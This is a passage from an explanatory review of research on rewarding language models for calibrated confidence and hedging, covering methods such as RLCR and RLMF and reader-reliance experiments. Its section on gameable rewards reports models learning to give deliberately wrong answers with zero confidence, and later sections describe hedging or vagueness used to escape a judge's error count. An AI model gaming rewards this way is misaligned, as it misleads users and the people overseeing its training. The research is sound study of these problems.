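| RLCR | 72.7%, 0.10, 0.67 | 50.9%, 0.25, 0.60 |
| RLCR after fine-tuning on examples | 72.2%, 0.08, 0.78 | 43.8%, 0.18, 0.66 |

After right-or-wrong training on HotpotQA, the model's accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) add up to 100%, so it stated almost complete confidence in every answer. The researchers asked this model for its confidence only in the final tests, so its stated confidence had never affected the reward.

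RLCR brought stated confidence much closer to accuracy on both training tasks. It also raised AUC, which PPO-M and PPO-C mostly failed to do.

The improvement carried over only partly to other question sets, where ECE was still 0.21 after training on HotpotQA and 0.25 after training on math. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

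The conference abstract of *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports "no loss in accuracy". A later version of the paper says only that accuracy stays strong, which fits the table better. RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a point on the training tasks, but on other tasks the math-trained model was 1.6 points less accurate than its counterpart trained with right-or-wrong rewards. Fine-tuning first on written examples of reasoning about uncertainty gave the best calibration on other tasks but lowered accuracy to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

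RLCR changes both the reward and the prompt, which asks the model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a number. Damani and colleagues tested the two changes separately on HotpotQA. Adding the analysis to the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113. The reward therefore accounts for most of the gain in calibration.

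### Rewards that a model can game

A proper scoring rule can reward deliberate errors if training also changes the answers. If the reward is only the squared-error term, without the point for being right, its average is −p(1 − p) when the stated confidence equals p, the chance that the answer is right. That average is −0.21 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, but 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong. The policy can therefore get the highest possible reward by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

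Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on this reward, and the model's accuracy fell to almost zero on all four of their datasets. Using a logarithmic rule alone had the same result.

Adding a point for correctness prevents this only if the scoring rule has a small enough weight. With weight k on the squared error, the average reward at the best report is

p − kp(1 − p)

When k is 1, this is p², which is never negative, but when k is 2, it is p(2p − 1), which is negative for any p below one half. For example, if k is 2 and the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being correct, an honest attempt gets an average reward of −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. With a logarithmic rule of weight 1, the deliberately wrong answer gets the higher reward whenever p is below about 65%.

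The table shows accuracy on questions from a version of HotpotQA with missing evidence.

| Reward | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Plus squared error, weight 1 (RLCR) | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Plus squared error, weight 2 | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Plus logarithmic rule, weight 1 | 20.2% | 2.0% |

The rewards that a model can game reduced accuracy most, in relative terms, on hard questions, where deliberate errors are most advantageous. At the end of training, some responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On a difficult math dataset, both of those rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. On an easier one, the squared-error version with weight 2 did no visible harm, even on hard problems that the model usually got wrong. A policy therefore may not learn to cheat during training even when the reward favors it, and Tan and colleagues leave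 open when it will.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by separating the answer from the confidence. The model first writes an answer, which the training program then holds fixed. The model next states its confidence from 0 to 10. Before rescaling, the reward is log q if the answer is right and log(1 − q) if it is wrong. The average reward is again highest when q equals p, but this rule punishes confident errors more severely than the squared error does. A wrong answer receives −2.3 at 90% confidence and −4.6 at 99%, while the squared-error penalty never exceeds 1. Because the logarithm has no lower limit, the researchers clip q slightly away from 0 and 1.

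They trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The model's ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its AUC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. In the same comparison, PPO-M and PPO-C had ECEs of 0.326 and 0.361. A separate classifier that used the model's internal activations had a slightly lower ECE than the trained model (0.019) but also a lower AUC (0.817).

The trained model also did better on medical exam questions, where ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On everyday-knowledge questions, ECE didn't improve (0.282 before and 0.293 after), but AUC rose from 0.543 to 0.639. Fixing the answers first protects accuracy, but unlike RLCR, this training can't improve the answers.

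A reward that can't be gamed may still penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. RLCR's penalty, (q − p)², is the same whether the model overstates or understates its confidence by 20 percentage points. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward of q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% lowers this reward by an average of 0.13 compared with stating 70%, while stating 50% lowers it by only 0.05.

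When a model can't estimate its chances of being right exactly, a reward that is harsher on overconfidence makes it safer to guess low. Across most of the models and datasets tested, harsher rewards of this kind produced less overconfident models. A developer can use such a reward to make a policy more cautious, at the risk of too much hedging.

### Rewarding what a reader concludes

None of these numerical rewards addresses the wording. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) instead reward a passage based on the predictions a reader makes from it. The passage can express doubt with numbers, hedges or lists of alternatives, as long as the reader ends up with accurate probabilities.

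In training, the model writes a paragraph on a topic, and a simulated reader uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer. Suppose the model writes a note about a patient with a 60% chance of having condition A, a 20% chance of having B, and a 20% chance of having C. The table shows the average reward for three versions of the note, with reader forecasts chosen for illustration.

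| What the note conveys | Reader's forecast for A, B and C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| A is likely, but B and C are possible | 60%, 20%, 20% | −0.95 |
| Nothing about the diagnosis | 33%, 33%, 33% | −1.10 |
| A is certain | 98%, 1%, 1% | −1.85 |

The hedged note earns the highest reward, and the confident one earns less than saying nothing. The model doesn't gain from deliberate errors here, because the reward depends on the probability of the right answer, not on whether the model predicted its own failure. A model that knows more can also earn a higher reward. If it could establish that the patient has A, a confident note would earn close to 0.

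Band and colleagues first sample many paragraphs on each topic from the base model and have another language model merge them into a summary. If 90% of the samples name one group as the answer to a music question and 5% name another, the summary gives both names, each with confidence that matches its share of the samples. The base model is trained to imitate these summaries before reinforcement learning starts, so that it produces statements of doubt that can be rewarded.

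In both human and automated evaluations, this made Llama 2 7B's text significantly better calibrated than text from models trained for factual accuracy, and just as accurate. The benefit also extended to scientific and biomedical questions, and to writing biographies, a task absent from the training.

LACIE, which Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal introduced in 2024, also uses a simulated audience. A speaker model answers a question, a listener model judges how confident the answer sounds, and DPO trains the speaker to sound confident when it is right and doubtful when it is wrong. Bani-Harouni and colleagues quote an ECE of 0.12 and an AUC of 0.72 for LACIE on TriviaQA. Both figures are worse than those for their own model, but the tasks differ because LACIE has to convey confidence through wording that a listener interprets, while their model outputs a number.

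The weakness of both methods is that they depend on the audience used in training. If a simulated reader takes "probably" to mean 60% and real readers take it to mean 80%, the policy will learn to mislead real readers. The human evaluation by Band and colleagues is some evidence that their simulated reader was realistic enough for the questions they tested.

### Matching words to a model's own consistency

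A model's stated confidence can also match its internal confidence instead of its accuracy. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) call this faithful calibration in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They estimate the internal confidence behind a sentence by sampling several responses and checking how consistently the responses support it. If half the samples agree with a sentence, its stated confidence should be about 50%.

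Their method, called RLMF, has the model attach a confidence number to every sentence and rewards numbers that match this consistency. It also asks the model to predict how well its numbers match. If F is the share of sentences whose numbers are close enough and F′ is the model's prediction of that share, then

Z = 1 − (F′ − F)²

For responses whose numbers match better than average, the training program multiplies that part of the learning signal by 1 + Z. If three of four sentences match, F is 0.75. A self-prediction of 0.95 then gives a multiplier of 1.96, and a self-prediction of 0.25 gives 1.75. The self-prediction therefore changes how strongly training reinforces a good response, but it can't make a poor response count as a good one.

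The reinforcement learning applies only to the numbers. Afterward, another language model rewrites the response with hedges that fit each number. The researchers keep the steps separate partly because reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few repeated phrases. Separating them also lets a developer change the style without retraining the model.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues report improvements of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning, with no loss of accuracy. Their hedged text beat the strongest alternative 96% of the time on average in human evaluations of qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness.

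However, a model can be consistently wrong. If it names Sydney as the capital of Australia in every sample, a confident "Sydney" is a perfectly faithful answer. To limit this, the full reward also includes terms for correct answers and for confidence that matches accuracy.

### When nobody can check the answers

Most of these methods need questions with known answers. RLCR and *Rewarding Doubt* need a right-or-wrong verdict on every response, and Band and colleagues' method needs the right answer to the reader's question. RLMF can measure consistency without an answer key, but its other reward terms require one. A learned reward model is least necessary for questions with known answers, because a program can grade the responses. Developers rely on reward models for advice, essays and open conversation, where there may be no agreed answer.

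Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that an LLM judge or a reward model could supply the verdicts instead. The policy would then learn to predict the grader's approval. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the grader accepts every right answer and a fifth of wrong ones, the chance of acceptance is 68%. A proper scoring rule would therefore reward a confidence of 68% rather than 60%.

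A grader that reacts to tone would cause a larger problem. When the policy reports the confidence that maximizes its reward, RLCR's average reward is the square of the chance that the grader accepts the answer, so the policy would gain from any wording that makes acceptance more likely. Some judges in EMBER rejected many right answers once they contained a hedge. If such a judge graded the full response, it would restore the penalty for hedging that right-or-wrong grading had removed. Showing the judge only the answer, without hedges or confidence numbers, would avoid this for short answers, but long advice can't easily be separated from its wording.

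Developers could also train a model on checkable questions and hope that accurate confidence carries over to other questions. RLCR's calibration transferred imperfectly to new question sets. The biographies that Band and colleagues tested are closer to ordinary writing, but they still consist mostly of facts that someone can look up, unlike advice on whether to take a job.

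## How much hedging should be rewarded?

A hedge should be rewarded when the answer is doubtful enough that the reader should check it. The right amount of hedging therefore depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm an error does. When no program can check the answers, developers depend on raters and judges, who can favor hedging too much or too little. Experiments with readers suggest that excessive hedging and overconfidence both do harm, and that the effects of overconfidence last longer.

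### Rewards that favored hedging

InstructGPT, from 2022, is an early example of too much hedging. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes answered a simple question by stating that there was no single answer and listing several possibilities. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed unknown factors such as the cannonball's density, and only then added that the pumpkin might crack or disintegrate.

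The researchers suspected that their own instructions caused the problem. They had told raters to reward epistemic humility, or honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, so raters may have preferred answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned this preference from them. The researchers didn't test this explanation. They also picked the question to illustrate the problem and didn't measure how often the problem occurred.

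This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that the RLHF model text-davinci-003 used more strengtheners than hedges, because the pumpkin answer presents the outcome itself as unpredictable without sounding unsure. Participants in the advice studies accepted advisers who described outcomes as unpredictable, but marked down those who were "not sure". Raters instructed to value humility could have rewarded "nobody can know" and still disliked "I don't know".

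A judge that looks for errors can also make hedging pay, because "a red or orange awning" is harder to fault than "a red awning". *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a safeguard against this in a method for training a model to write long image captions. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compares each new caption with a reference caption, lists the differences and checks them against the image. It rates each error's severity, and the training program converts the rating to a weight of 1, 1.25 or 1.6, with false claims at the top. In one version of the method,

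reward = ½ − ½ × (E − E′) / (1.6 × D)

where E and E′ are the total weights of the errors in the new caption and the reference, and D is the number of differences. (The program also keeps the fraction between −1 and 1.) A caption with the same total as the reference earns 0.5. The judge's instructions are to count a hedge as an error if the image is clear and to accept it if the image is ambiguous.

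The training program then adds a penalty that doesn't depend on the judge. It counts hedges with a word list and multiplies the reward by

e^(−0.1 × excess)

where the excess is the number of hedges beyond a free quota of one per 90 words. One extra hedge multiplies the reward by 0.905, and five multiply it by 0.61.

This penalty is roughly enough to cancel the gain from hedging. Suppose a caption has used up its quota, the judge lists ten differences and the reward is 0.5. Replacing one false claim with a hedge that the judge accepts would raise the reward to 0.55, but the penalty would then lower it to just under 0.5. If the judge listed only five differences, the same hedge would raise the reward to 0.6, and the penalty would lower it to 0.54, which is still above the original 0.5.

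| Result | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges per 100 words | 1.75 | 0.89 |
| False claims per caption (160 images) | 1.60 | 1.52 |
| Omitted facts per caption (same images) | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Errors per caption beyond the reference's (3,000 other images) | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The penalty halved the rate of hedging, from about once every 57 words to once every 112, which is a little under the free quota. The captions did not clearly become more accurate. Across 160 images, false claims changed by about 13 and omissions by about 6, which could easily be chance, and the error count on the larger set of images went up.

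The word list also counts hedges whether or not the doubt is justified. A 180-word caption of a blurry photo might need six hedges, and the judge might accept all of them. Four of them would still exceed the quota, so the caption would lose a third of its reward. Training compares eight captions of the same image, so it would favor captions with fewer hedges, even if the photo didn't justify confidence.

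### Vague answers

A model penalized for hedging can still avoid errors by making vaguer claims. Asked for the capital of Australia, it could replace "I think it's Canberra" with "It's a city in the southeast." The hedged answer could be wrong, but it gives the reader a specific claim to check. The vague answer is true and stated with full certainty, but it is nearly useless, and a search for hedging words would not flag it.

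*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models favor vague answers. Its illustration compares two answers about exercise, neither of which contains a hedge. The specific answer mentions visceral fat, inflammation and diabetes risk, while the vague one says that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being".

The test used 100 questions about language technology research, where a good answer should be specific. GPT-4o made an answer to each question vaguer, then rewrote the vague version to be specific again. Both answers in each pair were therefore GPT-4o rewrites, so a general preference for rewritten text can't be the explanation.

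Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The reward models chose the vague answer much more often than people did, and three LLM judges also favored it. The researchers suggest that vague statements are harder to prove wrong, so raters may have penalized them less in the training data.

Training reward models on extra pairs in which GPT-4o had made the rejected answer vaguer cut their disagreement with people about vagueness by 22.8 percentage points, while barely changing overall accuracy on RewardBench. But the vague answer always lost in these pairs, so a reward model could learn to penalize any broad statement, including a summary that ought to be broad. The same method seems to have overcorrected for list formatting, where disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for flattery, where it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

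Discouraging hedges could push a policy toward claiming less. *ClaimDiff-RL* reports results consistent with this from two comparison runs. In these runs, the judge gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10, with instructions to penalize needless hedging and to treat false claims as worse than omissions. The model learned to write much shorter captions, with fewer false claims and more missing facts. The instruction about omissions alone could explain this, so a clean test would change only the treatment of hedges.

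### What readers do with hedges

Whether too much or too little hedging is worse depends on how readers respond. In the reliance study by Zhou and colleagues, participants trusted plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as statements with strengtheners (expressions of certainty), so a model can't stay neutral by leaving out epistemic markers.

The researchers also ran a 50-round trivia game in which participants could learn from feedback after each choice. In each round, an AI agent called Marvin named a capital city, sounding either sure or unsure, and participants chose to rely on the answer or look it up later. Relying on a right answer earned one point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored zero.

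Three groups played different versions. In the calibrated version, Marvin used strengtheners for right answers and hedges for wrong ones, and participants made the better choice 97% of the time. Among the first 20 answers, the overconfident version had five wrong answers with strengtheners, and the underconfident version had five right answers with hedges. The last 30 rounds were calibrated for everyone.

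| Players | Good choices, first 20 rounds | Good choices, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident version | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident version | 66% | 98% |
| Someone who always follows the wording, in either version | 75% | 100% |

The last row follows from the design, since the wording is misleading in five of the first 20 rounds and in none of the rest. In those first 20 rounds, participants who met the overconfident Marvin did about as well as if they had followed the wording. Those who met the underconfident Marvin did worse, so the misplaced hedges seem to have confused them in other rounds too. But they recovered completely once the wording became reliable, while participants who had met the overconfident Marvin kept making mistakes.

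After 20 rounds, the overconfident group had made about two more good choices than the other group, but it lost that lead by about round 37. Over all 50 rounds, it made about 41 good choices, compared with about 43 for the other group. In a longer game, the difference would keep growing unless the participants' trust recovered.

The overconfident version also made Marvin's hedges less effective. Participants relied on its hedged answers 9% of the time, although every one of them was wrong. After seeing a few confident errors, participants may have concluded that Marvin's wording meant little in general.

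The game also treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Relying on a wrong answer scores −1 instead of 0, and looking up a right one scores 0 instead of 1, so each mistake loses one point. But looking up a capital takes a few seconds, while acting on a wrong drug dose can do permanent harm. For questions as serious as drug doses, overconfidence would be worse than the scoring reflects.

Zhou and colleagues recruited only 25 people for each version, all in the United States. They dropped the lowest-scoring 20% to remove careless participants, but this may also have removed some of the people Marvin misled most. The 86% average doesn't show whether confident errors slightly weakened everyone's judgment or made a few people stop relying on the wording altogether. For example, the average would also be 86% if three quarters of the group scored 98% and the rest chose at random.

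Marvin's wording was also far more informative than that of real models. The chat models were right 53% of the time when they used strengtheners and 32% of the time when they hedged. In the game, relying on their answers would earn an average of 0.06 points with a strengthener and lose 0.36 with a hedge. Readers would therefore benefit from not relying on hedged answers, but would gain almost nothing by relying on those with strengtheners.

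### Newer models and other languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models from 2024. They gave each model 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, with worked examples of how to add an epistemic marker. In a separate test, 45 bilingual people for each language except Mandarin saw the opening words of answers to hard geography questions, half of them in English, and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up.

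| Measure | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strengtheners | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's answers with strengtheners that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B's answers with strengtheners that were wrong | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |

Participants relied on English strengtheners less often than in the earlier study (66% instead of 89%), so the 90% figure does not hold across studies. They still relied on plain statements even more than on strengtheners. The Llama models were about equally accurate whether they used weak, moderate or strong markers, and GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it used strong ones.

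More hedging doesn't automatically make readers more careful. GPT-4o used weak markers in 59% of its Japanese answers, a much larger share than in English, but the same bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Hedges are common in ordinary Japanese, and Rathi and colleagues suggest that readers therefore discount them.

The researchers multiply the reliance rate by the error rate to estimate the risk that someone relies on a wrong answer. Among GPT-4o's answers with strengtheners, this estimate is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. GPT-4o used strengtheners in 42% of its English answers and at most 41% of its Japanese ones, so the risk from strengtheners across all answers is about 3.1% in English and no more than 4.8% in Japanese. If strengtheners were rare enough in Japanese, that risk could be lower than in English. The English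 figures are also less certain because GPT-4o followed the required format in only 29% of its English answers, and the researchers left out the rest.

### Whether a model's hedges mean anything

Readers can learn from hedges only if a model uses them consistently. If a model always wrote "perhaps" where a person would write "almost certainly", readers could still learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets for this consistency.

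As in RLMF, they estimate a model's confidence in each sentence by sampling more answers to the same question. The confidence is the share of those answers that don't contradict the sentence, as judged by a language model. They then average this confidence over all the sentences in one dataset where the model uses a given marker, and call the result the marker internal confidence. If "perhaps" appears in three sentences with confidence 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, its marker internal confidence is 0.7. They also treat the absence of a hedge as a marker.

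A marker's average was off by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model, for new questions from the same dataset. When Liu and Cohan applied averages from one dataset to another, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The same word can stand for different levels of confidence in different subjects. In several models, a marker's average tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, so "probably" may reflect more confidence on easy trivia than on hard science questions.

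The averages for different markers were similar, with a standard deviation of only 8% to 29% of their mean, so a model's choice of marker revealed little about its confidence. The small errors within a dataset therefore don't show that the models use their markers precisely.

The order of the markers initially appeared more stable. Liu and Cohan ranked each model's markers by average confidence and calculated how well the rankings agreed between datasets, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. They then repeated the calculation without the unhedged sentences.

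| Model | Agreement with unhedged sentences included | Agreement among markers only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |

In four of these five models, much of the agreement came from whether the model hedged at all. This carried some information about the model's confidence, but which hedge it chose carried much less. In such models, a reward that favors "possibly" over "probably" for a doubtful answer would have little existing behavior to reinforce, while a reward for hedging the right sentences would have more.

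The method may understate the differences between markers. "It could be Sydney" is harder to contradict than "It's Sydney", so the checker may miss some disagreement with hedged sentences and overestimate the model's confidence in them.

Prompting did not solve the problem. Liu and Cohan told four models that they had good access to their own uncertainty, a prompt that earlier work had found to bring their wording closer to human usage. The markers' averages became more alike in all four models; in Llama-3.1-8B, their standard deviation fell from 29% of the mean to 13%.

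Words may still be able to convey this information. Participants in the trivia game used hedges very well when the hedges were accurate. The 13 models had no special training in choosing their markers, whereas some of the methods that reward accurate confidence teach a model to match its wording to a probability.

### Which hedges to penalize

The case for penalizing hedges is strongest when a model hedges nearly everything. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time. In the trivia game, people who relied on all its answers would earn an average of 0.6 points per question. If it hedged every answer and people relied on only 10% of them, they would earn 0.06. They would look up many correct answers, and the hedges wouldn't help them find the wrong ones. If they learned to ignore the hedges instead, as Japanese readers partly seem to do, a justified warning would no longer have much effect.

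It also makes sense to penalize hedging meant to keep a judge from marking an answer wrong. If a captioning model writes "a red or orange awning" for a clear photo of a red awning, the reader learns less and the only benefit is a higher score. The pumpkin answer is similar, because the unknowns it lists hardly change what a fast cannonball would do.

One reason to tolerate some unnecessary hedges is that readers take a plain statement as confident, so removing a hedge from a doubtful answer misleads them more than it would if they read plain wording as neutral. The trivia game suggests that readers also recover faster from needless hedges than from confident errors. Finally, training with a reward that can't detect errors will remove justified hedges along with useless ones.

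How many hedges to tolerate depends on how harmful an error is. If readers rely on every plain answer and look up every hedged one, the abstention threshold of L/(1 + L) applies to hedges too. At the game's penalty of L = 1, only answers with less than a 50% chance of being right need a hedge. At a penalty of 9, which might suit a question about drug doses, an answer with an 85% chance of being right should have one. A fixed quota of hedges per 90 words would allow too many for the first kind of question and too few for the second.

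A developer who has to rely on a judge could instead penalize only hedges on claims that the judge has confirmed. *ClaimDiff-RL* already collects a verdict on each difference between captions, so the developer could penalize "possibly red" in the caption of a clear photo but not a blurry one. The judge would still make mistakes; in an audit of about 300 of its verdicts, human experts agreed with 87%. The developer could also use the verdicts to check whether the word-list penalty mostly removed hedges on true claims or on false ones, which the published comparison doesn't report.
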